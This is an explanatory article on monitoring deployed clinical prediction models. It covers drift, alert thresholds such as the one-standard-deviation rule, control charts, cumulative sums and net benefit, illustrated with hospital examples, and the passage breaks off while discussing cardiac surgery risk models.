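# When to Retrain or Retire a Deployed Clinical Prediction Model

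## Clinical prediction models in use, and the parts of a trigger

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease now, or to suffer an event such as sepsis or death within a set time. Older models were mostly regression equations with a modest number of inputs. Newer ones often use machine learning on hundreds of inputs from the electronic health record, and many score every eligible patient automatically. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, most commonly to predict the health trajectories or risks of inpatients, according to the federal health technology office ASTP (2025). Some models come with the record system. Epic, a large vendor of such systems, has a deterioration model running at hundreds of hospitals, according to *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*.

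A model is trained on past patients, but the hospital keeps changing after the training data end. Laboratories replace tests, new drugs lengthen survival, and clinics start to draw different populations. Healthcare Dive reported from the same federal survey that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after implementation, though ASTP found that fewer did so for all or most of their models. Someone then has to decide how large a change in the monitored values justifies updating or withdrawing the model. One simple rule is to act when a value moves by more than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Whether that rule makes sense depends on which value moves and at what stage it arises between the patient's record and the patient's care.

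### From features to outcome

Predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. One example is a model from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, which Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) describe in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*. They used the records of 26,525 patients who visited the system's oncology clinics in the first half of 2016. They turned each record into 559 features, the inputs to the model: age and sex, counts of past diagnosis codes, and summaries of laboratory results from the previous 180 days. The model uses these features to compute a prediction, the probability that the patient will die within 180 days of the visit.

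A predicted risk affects care only when someone ties an action to it. The cut-off is the predicted risk at or above which a model alerts a clinician or recommends an action. In a test at one community practice, the Penn team set the cut-off at 30% and printed weekly lists of the patients who met it. Fifteen clinicians assessed 171 listed patients and judged 100 of them suitable for a conversation about goals and end-of-life wishes.

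A model's effect on care also depends on how clinicians respond to its output, and their response often limits that effect. In a later randomized trial with 20,506 patients, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, mortality predictions combined with prompts to oncology clinicians raised the share of high-risk encounters with a serious illness conversation from 3.4% to 13.5%. More than 86% of high-risk encounters still had no such conversation, though some of those patients may have had one at another visit. Uptake is the extent to which clinicians see, open, accept and act on a model's output, and it can change even when the model does not.

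The last part of the chain is the label, the recorded outcome that shows whether a prediction was right. For the Penn model, the label was a death within 180 days, taken from the health record or from the Social Security Administration's national file of deaths.

### Measuring whether the predictions are right

Four measures recur in monitoring plans. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. If one patient who died and one who lived are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The three versions of the Penn model scored between 0.86 and 0.88.

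Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) depend on the cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, and PPV is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the outcome. In one Penn version, a cut-off of 27% flagged 2% of patients. Of those, 51.3% died within 180 days, compared with 3.4% of everyone else. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 10 deaths among the 20 flagged and 33 among the 980 not flagged. The PPV is therefore about one half, but the sensitivity is less than a quarter (10 of 43 deaths), even though the model's AUC is 0.88.

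A lower cut-off catches more of the deaths but also gives more false alarms. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes showing clinical teams at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto this trade-off before a model goes live. In its illustration, covering ten months of patients, a cut-off of 0.586 gives 72 alerts with a PPV of 54% and a sensitivity of 19%. Lowering it to 0.192 gives 494 alerts with a PPV of 31% and a sensitivity of 75%. If each alert calls in a scarce palliative care specialist, the team may well prefer the higher cut-off. Anyone who later finds that PPV has dropped should therefore first check whether somebody moved the cut-off.

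Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Among patients with a predicted 20% risk of death, for example, about 20% should die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for ovarian cancer with an AUC of 0.91 in a new group of 894 women, among whom 23% more cancers occurred than the model had predicted. The AUC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no patient would then reach the cut-off. The Penn version that went to clinicians belonged to a family of models that also systematically underestimated risk, in this case the risk of death, though less severely. With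 a fixed cut-off of 30%, a patient whose true risk is 35% but whose predicted risk is 25% never appears on the list.

### Three kinds of drift

If X is a patient's features and y is the outcome, then P(X) is the distribution of features across patients, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|X) is the probability of the outcome given those features, which the model tries to estimate. A working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, classifies drift by which of these has changed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's taxonomy, with clinical causes for each kind of drift.

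Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. In one case, a software update to a mammography scanner slightly altered the images, which tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests.

The group calls a change in outcome prevalence, P(y), target drift. The COVID-19 pandemic caused target drift by changing rates of pneumonia and death.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), so that the same inputs now carry a different risk. Vaccination against COVID-19 is an example, because it made infected patients less likely to die than earlier patients with the same inputs. Vaccination also made the disease rarer, so one cause can produce two kinds of drift at once.

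The overlap extends beyond shared causes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines each kind of shift by what stays fixed as well as by what changes. In its definition of a prevalence change, P(X|y) stays fixed, so the patients who die look the same as before, but there are more of them. By Bayes' rule, P(y|X) must then change too. Suppose some pattern of laboratory results is three times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. When 4% of all patients die, a patient with that pattern has a risk of about 11%. When 8% die, the risk is about 21%. A model trained in the first period will underestimate risk in the second. The AUC will not reveal this, because the odds of death rise by the same factor for every patient, which leaves the model's ranking intact.

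The MHRA group's taxonomy lists a change of cut-off under concept drift, where it fits poorly. Moving a cut-off changes only how many patients the model flags, not P(y|X). A monitoring team should log it as a change in how the hospital uses the model.

Rotalinti and colleagues stress that a fall in performance does not by itself show which kind of drift has occurred. The US Veterans Health Administration, for example, uses a risk score to estimate the chance of hospitalization or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans a year, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPV in that top tenth fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Over the same years, the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans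 to 3.0%, and 19 of the model's features shifted noticeably.

PPV alone does not show why it fell, but sensitivity hardly changed and the model always flagged about a tenth of patients, so PPV had to fall in proportion to prevalence. That predicts a PPV of 14.4% (18.3% × 3.0/3.8), so the drop in prevalence accounts for almost all of the drop in PPV. It is harder to say why the outcome became rarer. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so the features, as the model weighs them, did not indicate a healthier population. This suggests concept drift, perhaps because veterans who would once have gone into hospital stayed away during the pandemic. Concept drift would also fit the finding that performance fell just as much when Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the model without the features they had linked to drift.

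### What a trigger contains

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that specifies a signal, a baseline, a limit and an action. The signal is the quantity to watch. The baseline is the data or period to compare it with, such as the training data or the first months of use. The limit is the size of change at which the trigger fires, and the action is what happens then.

Guan and colleagues write the version for measured performance as an inequality:

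m(current data) < m(validation data) − δ

Here m is a measure such as the AUC or PPV, the baseline comes from the validation data, and δ is the limit. With a baseline PPV of 49% and a δ of 10 percentage points, the trigger fires when PPV drops below 39%. Features and predictions have no right answer to compare with, so the signal is the distance between their current and baseline distributions, and the trigger fires when that distance exceeds the limit.

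The inequality omits the action, which is the part hospitals most need to settle beforehand. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify the metrics, when to review them, who must respond and what follow-up that person should take. By comparison, "act on a change of more than one standard deviation" provides little more than a limit. It does not specify the signal or the baseline, and "act" could mean anything from looking at the data to switching the model off.

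There are four places along the chain from data to care where a hospital can take a signal. For a model that predicts death within six months they look like this:

| Signal | What a team might track | When the value is available |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Average age; share of patients with a recent albumin result | At the moment of prediction |
| Predictions | Average predicted risk; share of patients above the cut-off | At the moment of prediction |
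| Clinicians' use | Share of alerts that a clinician opens; share that lead to a recorded conversation | Hours to weeks after the alert |
| Performance | AUC, sensitivity, PPV, calibration | After six months, plus the time that death records take to arrive |

Performance is the only signal that has to wait for labels, but it is also the only one that directly shows whether the predictions are still right. For long prediction windows, such as six-month mortality, Yan and colleagues suggest comparing features and predictions with the training data until the labels arrive. Their program recomputes both comparisons every night over the previous month. Signals about use require the hospital to record the response to predictions. Mayo Clinic built this into Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. According to the trial protocol *Improving time to palliative care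 review with predictive modeling*, a human operator reviews the predictions and enters an assessment of each case.

### Investigating is not the same as changing the model

Control Tower also shows why choosing the action needs as much thought as setting the limit. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the monitoring team noticed a gradual decline in troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that did not exist in the training data, so results filed under that code never reached the model. The team solved the problem by linking the new code to the old feature. The monitoring had detected real drift, but retraining would have been a mistake because the new model would have learned from records in which many troponin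 results seemed to be missing.

A trigger to investigate therefore needs a different limit from a trigger to change the model. Rotalinti and colleagues draw both limits on one chart, as a warning level and a higher action level. The warning level can be set low, since a false alarm takes up only staff time. At Mayo, a routine check took five to ten minutes, twice a week. Setting the level in advance still matters, because one analyst may dismiss a 5% shift in a feature that a colleague would treat as urgent.

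Changing the model requires stronger evidence. Faust and colleagues would first rule out faults in the data supply, and then always retrain if the loss of performance is significant and sustained, with each team defining those two terms for its own setting. They could not apply this test directly to their own model. They had put off building the data feed that would have recorded which patients received palliative care, so they had no labels and could only infer a loss of performance from shifts in the predictions and features.

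Pausing a model is a separate decision, and a hospital can make it before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Under Mayo's protocol, if a feature disappears entirely from the model's input, staff receive a message not to use the tool until the team has fixed it.

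## What a change of one standard deviation means

The one-standard-deviation rule comes from a monitoring plan in the appendix of *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Stanford Health Care assesses AI models. The plan covers a model that estimates the chance that a patient aged 50 or over will be found within a year to have peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. It tracks four measures: the model's sensitivity for patients diagnosed soon after the prediction (within three months, for example), the distribution of its input features, the distribution of its predictions, and the rate at which staff and patients take up the follow-up test. A change of more than one standard deviation in any of them calls for a review. The team checks every quarter in the first year, then annually if the process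 stabilizes.

Under the original rule, crossing the limit triggers an investigation. Engineers look for faults in the data supply, and the data science team then decides whether to leave the model alone, update it or recommend retiring it. Callahan and colleagues give no reason for setting the limit at one standard deviation, and no published study appears to have tested how many failing models such a limit catches or how often it raises false alarms. The limit is best treated as a convention. Keyes and colleagues set out Stanford's newer framework, which covers system integrity, performance and impact.

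Published numerical limits of any kind are rare, partly because systematic monitoring is rare. Most of the institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* relied on ad hoc methods. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for formal statistical tests in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2026), validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

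Some teams have published limits in other units. In *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, a cancer model stays in production only if its AUC remains within 0.10 of the originally validated value, both overall and in each patient group. The team tried this rule in a 77-day simulated deployment. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* describes a model that detects antibiotic-resistant *Klebsiella* bacteria. Its monitoring plan calls for immediate retraining if any of four measures falls below a set minimum, which for sensitivity is 0.55. The minimums match the model's performance on recent monitoring data. If that is its true performance, each measure will fall below its minimum about half the time by chance. As a safeguard, a retrained model goes live only if its AUC on recent data is at least as high as the old model's.

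### Three yardsticks

Stanford's plan does not specify which standard deviation to use. A monitoring team could use the spread across individual patients, the spread across past months, or the amount a monthly figure should vary by chance. These can differ by a factor of ten or more.

A model at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, provides numbers for all three. It predicts whether a blood culture drawn in the emergency department will grow bacteria. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues followed the model for a year, during which it scored about 253 patient visits a month (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, 2023).

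The patient-level standard deviation is the spread across individuals. The middle half of the patients in the Amsterdam training data were between 52 and 76 years old, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 years if ages were roughly normally distributed. A shift of one standard deviation would therefore move a department's typical patient from age 66 to 84, or to 48. In general, after a shift that large, the average new patient lies beyond 84% of the old ones. Real changes are usually much smaller. Between the training data and the monitored year, which fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, median age fell by one year and median temperature fell by 0.2°C, about a sixth of its standard deviation. The largest shift in the published comparison is a rise in median creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from 85 to 106. That is about half a standard deviation, and it may be a misprint,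 because the upper and lower quartiles both fell.

Sampling error is how much a monthly figure would vary if nothing changed except which patients happened to arrive. For an average, it equals the patient-level standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. The square root of 253 is about 16, so chance alone should make the average age of Amsterdam's patients vary by about 1.1 years from month to month.

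The month-to-month standard deviation is the spread of past monthly figures. It contains the sampling error plus any real differences between months, such as a winter rise in infections:

(month-to-month SD)² = (sampling error)² + (SD of real differences between months)²

A hospital can compare how much the figure varied across past months with how much sampling error alone would make it vary. If it varied no more than that, there is no sign that anything besides chance was moving it.

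| Signal in Amsterdam | Patient-level SD | Sampling error for a month of 253 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 18 years | 1.1 years |
| Average temperature | 1.2°C | 0.07°C |
| Share of cultures that are positive | 34 percentage points | 2.1 percentage points |
| Share of patients admitted | 48 percentage points | 3.0 percentage points |
| AUC | None, since one patient has no AUC | 0.05 |

For features, Stanford's plan compares each month with the retrospective test set, the historical data on which the team tested the model. A single set of patients directly yields only a patient-level standard deviation, so that is the natural reading of "standard deviation" here. For predictions, the plan sets the limit at a change of more than one standard deviation in the mean, which suggests that it uses the patient-level standard deviation there too. The plan states no baseline for sensitivity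 or uptake, and a newly deployed model has no past months from which to calculate one.

On the patient-level reading, a trigger set at one standard deviation can miss large changes in yes-or-no signals, such as whether the model flagged a patient. If a share *p* of patients are flagged, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 30 percentage points when 10% are flagged. The trigger would then not fire until the model flagged 40% of patients, and it could never fire on a fall, because the share cannot drop below zero. A fall could not fire the trigger from any starting share under one half. For example, if 40% of the patients scored by Mayo's Control Tower had a troponin result, losing every one of those results would be a change of only 0.8 standard deviations.

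Sampling error has the opposite weakness, because it shrinks as patient numbers grow. Kolla and colleagues found that PPV fell by four percentage points among high-risk veterans. That fall is about a tenth of a patient-level standard deviation, but it is more than 70 times the sampling error because the group included about half a million veterans. With that many patients, a limit of one sampling error would trigger alerts for changes far too small to affect anyone's care. A team can use sampling error to judge whether a change is likely to be real, but deciding whether it matters takes clinical judgement.

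### How often a stable model sets off the alarm

A change of one standard deviation is routine when the standard deviation is calculated from past months. If a monthly signal is normally distributed, the months are independent, and the team knows the true baseline average and standard deviation, the signal falls within one standard deviation of its average in 68.3% of stable months. A trigger that fires on any larger change, in either direction, therefore gives a false alarm in the other 31.7%.

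Watching several signals raises the false alarm rate. Four independent signals all stay within one standard deviation with probability 0.683⁴, or 22%, so at least one fires in 78% of stable months. A team that reviews its models quarterly would see a false alarm in about three of every four reviews. At a limit of three standard deviations, one signal fires in 0.27% of stable months and at least one of four in about 1.1%.

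Real signals are seldom independent. Older patients, for example, tend to receive higher predicted risks. If all four signals always moved together, they would fire in 32% of months, as a single signal would. For normally distributed signals, any other pattern of correlation gives a rate between 32% and 78%.

"The distribution of input features" may also refer to hundreds of signals. A limit of one standard deviation on the monthly average of each of the Penn mortality model's 559 features would trigger about 177 alerts in a typical stable month. Raising the limit to three standard deviations would reduce that to one or two.

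Alarms have a positive predictive value, just as the model's predictions do. Suppose a signal has really moved by two standard deviations in 5% of months and is stable in the rest. A limit of one standard deviation catches 84% of the months with a real change, but only about one alarm in eight is genuine. A limit of three standard deviations makes about three alarms in four genuine, but catches only 16% of those months. The one-standard-deviation limit may be adequate as a warning level, but if it led straight to retraining, the hospital would refit a stable model several times a year in response to noise.

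### Control charts, run rules and cumulative sums

Factories faced this problem long before hospitals did, and their main tool was the control chart, which plots a figure over time between upper and lower limits, commonly set three standard deviations from the average. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) argue that hospitals should use such tools to monitor clinical AI, and that dedicated teams should run them. They distinguish common-cause variation, the predictable scatter of a system working as usual, from special-cause variation, which arises when something unexpected has changed. A control chart should raise an alarm only for special-cause variation.

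The basic version, the Shewhart chart, judges each point separately. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, gives the average wait for a false alarm as one divided by the chance of a false alarm at each point. With limits set at three standard deviations, that is 1/0.0027, or 370 points, which is about 31 years of monthly figures. Limits this wide also make the chart slow to detect a real change. If the true average moves by one standard deviation and stays there, each new monthly figure has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, so the average wait for an alarm is 44 months.

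Run rules also check for patterns among points that are individually unremarkable. One rule signals a change when at least four of five successive points lie more than one standard deviation from the average on the same side. In a stable process, any given set of five months meets that condition about 0.6% of the time, whereas a single month falls beyond one standard deviation 32% of the time. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the chance that five months meet the condition rises to about 19%. Another common rule looks for eight points in a row on the same side of the average. Each added rule speeds up detection but also adds some false alarms.

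A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from month to month. To detect a fall, a team expresses each month's figure as *d*, the number of standard deviations by which it lies below the baseline average, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *d* − *k*)

The trigger fires when the total exceeds a limit, *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting *k* at half the size of the shift the team wants to detect quickly, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. If the baseline AUC is 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model then scores 0.73 every month, each month adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, which passes a limit of 5 in the eleventh month. A single bad month of 0.68 adds 1.5, and a few normal months bring the total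 back to zero.

The table compares these methods when the baseline is known and the months are independent. The figures for three standard deviations and for the cumulative sum come from JMP, another maker of statistics software. Those for one and two standard deviations follow from the normal distribution.

| Trigger | Average months between false alarms | Average months to detect a lasting shift of 1 SD | Average months to detect a lasting shift of 3 SD |
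|---|---|---|---|
| Any month beyond 1 SD | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Any month beyond 2 SD | 22 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Any month beyond 3 SD | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative sum (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | 465 | 10 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a small, lasting decline four times as fast as the three-standard-deviation limit, with fewer false alarms. The three-standard-deviation limit is slightly faster at detecting a sudden large failure, such as a broken data feed. A hospital can run both. The one-standard-deviation limit appears fastest only because it fires every three months, whether or not the model's performance has changed.

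An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent months the most weight and, like the cumulative sum, is suited to detecting small, lasting shifts. Feng and colleagues illustrate the cumulative sum with a simulated model that predicts blood pressure from two inputs, scoring one new patient at each step. They changed the relation between the inputs and the outcome at step 30, and the chart signaled a change at step 35. They could check every patient because each prediction has its own error. An AUC needs a batch of patients, so a monthly AUC chart cannot react within days. Recent work on clinical AI has used cumulative sums both to track performance and to find inputs unlike the training data, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

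### A year of blood cultures in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam study applied Shewhart charts to a model running on live patient data. The model uses age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory results to find patients whose risk of a bloodstream infection is low enough that doctors could skip the blood culture. It ran in the background of the hospital's record system from October 2021 to September 2022. Doctors did not see its predictions, so the predictions could not influence who had a culture or how patients were treated. The team compared the last prediction from each of 3,035 emergency visits with the culture result, and 13.4% of the cultures were positive.

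Each month, Schinkel and colleagues calculated the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the Brier score. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The team also charted population figures such as admissions and deaths.

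| Monthly figure | Average | Lowest month | Highest month | Outside control limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | No |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.50 | No |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.114 | No |
| Positive cultures | 13.4% | 9.2% | 15.6% | No |
| Hospital admissions | 63.4% | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, a decline |

Admissions fell during the year, which the team attributes largely to changing COVID-19 rules and treatment and perhaps to milder illness. About 11% of the visits involved COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. Because no performance measure left its control limits, the team concluded that the model was robust and needed no recalibration. Charts extended to February 2023 showed the same pattern.

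An AUC that ranges from 0.68 to 0.86 may not look stable, but sampling error accounts for almost all of the spread. A standard approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, gives the sampling error (SE) of an AUC of size *A* from the number of patients with the outcome, *p*, and without it, *n*:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*p* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*pn*)

where Q₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). An average month in Amsterdam had 253 visits, of which about 34 had a positive culture and 219 did not. With an AUC of 0.78, the sampling error is 0.049. The small number of positive cultures causes most of this uncertainty. Twelve draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would span about 0.16 on average, and the actual span was 0.18.

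Schinkel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.02 for the AUC, which is too small for the range they report. Twelve values that average 0.78 and include both 0.68 and 0.86 must have a standard deviation above 0.03, even if the other ten are all close to the average. The chart is also inconsistent with 0.02. With that standard deviation, the three-standard-deviation limits would have been 0.72 and 0.84, and both the worst and the best month would have fallen outside them. The 0.02 may be the standard error of the yearly average, which would be about that size.

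The discrepancy changes how often a one-standard-deviation rule would flag the model. With a limit of 0.05, the rule would have flagged any month with an AUC outside the range from 0.73 to 0.83, including the months at 0.68 and 0.86. Chance alone would put a stable model outside that range in about four months a year. With the reported 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.76 and 0.80, and a stable model would fall outside it in about eight months out of twelve. Either way, the hospital would have spent the year investigating a model that showed no sign of decline. The cancer team's limit, a fall of 0.10 in AUC, would have flagged Amsterdam's model only in its worst month, when the fall was right at the limit. In a hospital with a quarter as many patients, though, sampling error would double and a stable model would exceed that limit in about 15% of months.

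The absence of control violations is weak evidence of stability. With a monthly sampling error of 0.049, three-standard-deviation limits lie at about 0.63 and 0.93. If the AUC had dropped from a known baseline of 0.78 to 0.73 at the start of the year and stayed there, the chance of any month crossing those limits would have been only about 24%. The yearly average of 0.78 is better evidence because pooling all 3,035 visits cuts the sampling error to about 0.014. That average is within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from the model's earlier validations, so a large, lasting fall is unlikely.

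The Brier score is weaker evidence of good calibration than the team suggests. Predicting a 13.4% risk for every patient would give a score of 0.116, not much worse than the model's 0.10.

Amsterdam's charts also used averages and limits calculated from the year being monitored. Such charts can show a change within that year but not a difference between it and the training data. In the training data, 11.5% of cultures were positive, compared with 13.4% in the monitored year. That difference is about two and a half times what sampling error would explain, but a chart centred on 13.4% could not show it as a violation.

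### Seasons, correlated months and short baselines

The false-alarm figures above assume independent months and a known baseline. Hospitals rarely have either.

Respiratory infections, for instance, rise every winter and change who comes to an emergency department. Suppose a signal normally runs 1.5 standard deviations higher in winter and the baseline comes from summer. The signal would cross a one-standard-deviation limit in about 70% of winter months. A baseline covering the whole year avoids this but has a wider spread, which can hide real changes. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value from known sources of variation, such as the time of year, and charting the difference between the actual and expected values. A hospital needs more than one year of data to estimate a seasonal pattern. With a single year, as in Amsterdam, a seasonal dip can look the same as the start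 of a lasting decline.

Neighbouring months may also resemble each other because the same chronically ill patients return or a staffing problem lasts for weeks. False alarms then come in clusters, especially with run rules and cumulative sums, which use a run of similar values as evidence of change. The resemblance can also distort the limits, because the type of chart used in Amsterdam usually estimates the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive months. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, those differences are too small, and limits meant to lie at three standard deviations lie at about 2.1. The false-alarm rate for a single signal rises from 0.27% to about 3.4%.

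Overlapping data create the same problem artificially. In the Toronto program's nightly comparisons, for example, consecutive results share nearly all their patients. One unusual day stays in the calculation for a month and can set off an alarm night after night. A team should count those alarms as one event.

A short baseline makes the estimates of both the average and the standard deviation less certain. If a team estimates both from six stable months, a three-standard-deviation limit will give a false alarm in about 4% of later months, roughly 14 times the nominal rate. With twelve baseline months, the figure is about 1.5%. For a one-standard-deviation limit, a six-month baseline raises the false alarm rate from 32% to about 40%. These rates are averages over many possible baselines. If a hospital's first six months happened to vary unusually little, its limits will stay too tight until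 someone recalculates them.

A new model has no past months to draw on, but a team can calculate the sampling error from the expected number of patients and use it to set provisional limits. These will be too tight if real conditions vary between months, so the team should compare them with the actual month-to-month spread as data build up. When patient numbers are small, pooling months reduces the sampling error. In Amsterdam, a quarterly AUC would have a sampling error of about 0.028, so a fall of 0.05 would be easier to detect, but the hospital would have to wait three months for each value.

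## Falls in measured performance

When a team has prompt labels that it trusts, it can measure AUC, PPV or calibration directly and compare the results with the model's past performance, or with a fixed minimum below which the model no longer helps patients. A control chart helps the team judge whether a fall in performance is real, but a real fall may still be too small to matter to patients.

### Relative limits and fixed floors

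A relative limit is the largest fall from the baseline that a hospital will tolerate, for example 0.05 in AUC. A hospital can set one without first agreeing how good the model has to be. Such a limit also tends to give early warning, because a model that starts well can lose a lot of performance before it becomes useless. A sudden fall often means something has broken, which is worth fixing even if the model still performs acceptably.

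A relative limit measures only the change from a baseline, so a model that was poor at the start can stay poor for years without crossing it. The baseline may also be too high. *Time-split validation* reports a *Klebsiella* model with an AUC of 0.909 in cross-validation on its training data but 0.833 on the next year's bacteria. A limit of 0.05 below the first figure would have been crossed almost at once. Resetting the baseline can instead hide a gradual decline. If a team resets it every year, a model that loses 0.04 a year never crosses a limit of 0.05, although after four years it has lost 0.16.

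A fixed floor avoids these problems because it does not depend on the baseline. But someone has to justify the chosen value, and a model that starts far above the floor can decline for a long time before it triggers a review.

Dolin and colleagues turn the two kinds of limit into two hypothesis tests. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, and the team rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In the table, M₀ is baseline performance, M₁ is current performance, and τ is the largest tolerable fall.

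| Test | Null hypothesis | What a hospital can conclude if it rejects the null |
|---|---|---|
| Performance deviation | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | Performance has fallen by more than the tolerable amount, though it may still be good enough |
| Specification threshold | M₁ ≥ floor | Performance is below the minimum, though it may always have been |

A type I error is a false alarm, and the team sets its maximum rate in advance, commonly at 5%. A type II error is a missed failure. Its rate depends on how far the model's performance has fallen and how many labelled patients the team has.

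Amsterdam's blood culture model shows how much the number of patients matters when testing for a fall in performance. Suppose the hospital had set a minimum AUC of 0.75. With one month of data and a 5% false alarm rate, it could conclude that the true AUC was below the minimum only if the measured AUC was below about 0.67, and even the worst month of the year measured 0.68. If the true AUC had dropped to 0.70, the hospital would have missed the failure about 73% of the time with one month of data and about 4% of the time with a full year.

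Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the model is performing acceptably. Dolin and colleagues recommend the deviation test for demonstrating sustained performance, but their version cannot do this because its null hypothesis is that performance is acceptable. A hospital that wants positive evidence has to reverse the hypotheses and test whether the data rule out performance below the floor. In Amsterdam, a single month would then need an AUC above about 0.83. A monthly AUC between 0.67 and 0.83 would be inconclusive under either test. The yearly average of 0.78 is high enough, because a full year of data lowers the required AUC to about 0.77.

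The deviation test needs more data than the floor test if the baseline is an estimate. When both periods contain the same number of patients, the sampling error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either estimate alone.

### Net benefit as a basis for the floor

A floor for AUC is hard to justify clinically, because no AUC corresponds to a particular amount of good or harm. Net benefit comes closer. It counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it flags wrongly:

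net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP is the number of flagged patients who do not, *n* is the total number of patients, and *t* is the cut-off. The cut-off sets the penalty for false positives because a clinic that acts at a risk of 10%, for example, is willing to treat nine patients unnecessarily to treat one who needs it.

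At its cut-off of 27%, the Penn mortality model flags 20 of every 1,000 patients, of whom about 10.3 die within 180 days and 9.7 do not. If the clinic chose that cut-off because it would accept 2.7 unneeded conversations for each timely one, each false alarm offsets 1/2.7, or 0.37, of a timely conversation. The model's net benefit is then 10.3 − 9.7 × 0.37, or 6.7 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 6.7 dying patients with no false alarms.

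The alternatives to using a model are to act on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and to act on everybody. Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model has a higher net benefit than acting on nobody if its PPV is above the cut-off, and a higher net benefit than acting on everybody if the outcome rate among unflagged patients is below the cut-off. The Penn model meets both conditions at its cut-off of 27%, with a PPV of 51.3% and an outcome rate of 3.4% among unflagged patients.

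These checks set a clinically meaningful minimum for performance, which a model can still meet after it has breached a relative limit. If the Penn model's PPV dropped from 51% to 40% while it still flagged 20 patients, the drop would exceed a relative limit of 10 percentage points. Net benefit would fall by nearly half, to 3.6 per 1,000, but using the list would still be better than having none. The hospital would have good reason to repair the model but could reasonably keep using it in the meantime.

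Net benefit also reflects calibration errors that AUC does not measure. If a model overestimates risk, low-risk patients cross the cut-off and lower the flagged group's PPV, possibly below *t*. If it underestimates risk, patients who need care stay below the cut-off. Hoessly warns, however, that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the cut-off isn't based on the real harms and benefits of the action. Net benefit estimates also have sampling error, so a team should report them with an interval.

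### When the two limits disagree

*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows how a relative limit can single out the wrong models. The researchers used records of 227,087 UK heart operations to predict death in hospital. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016, then followed them from January 2017 to March 2019 alongside EuroSCORE II, an established European risk score. They combined five performance measures into one composite score.

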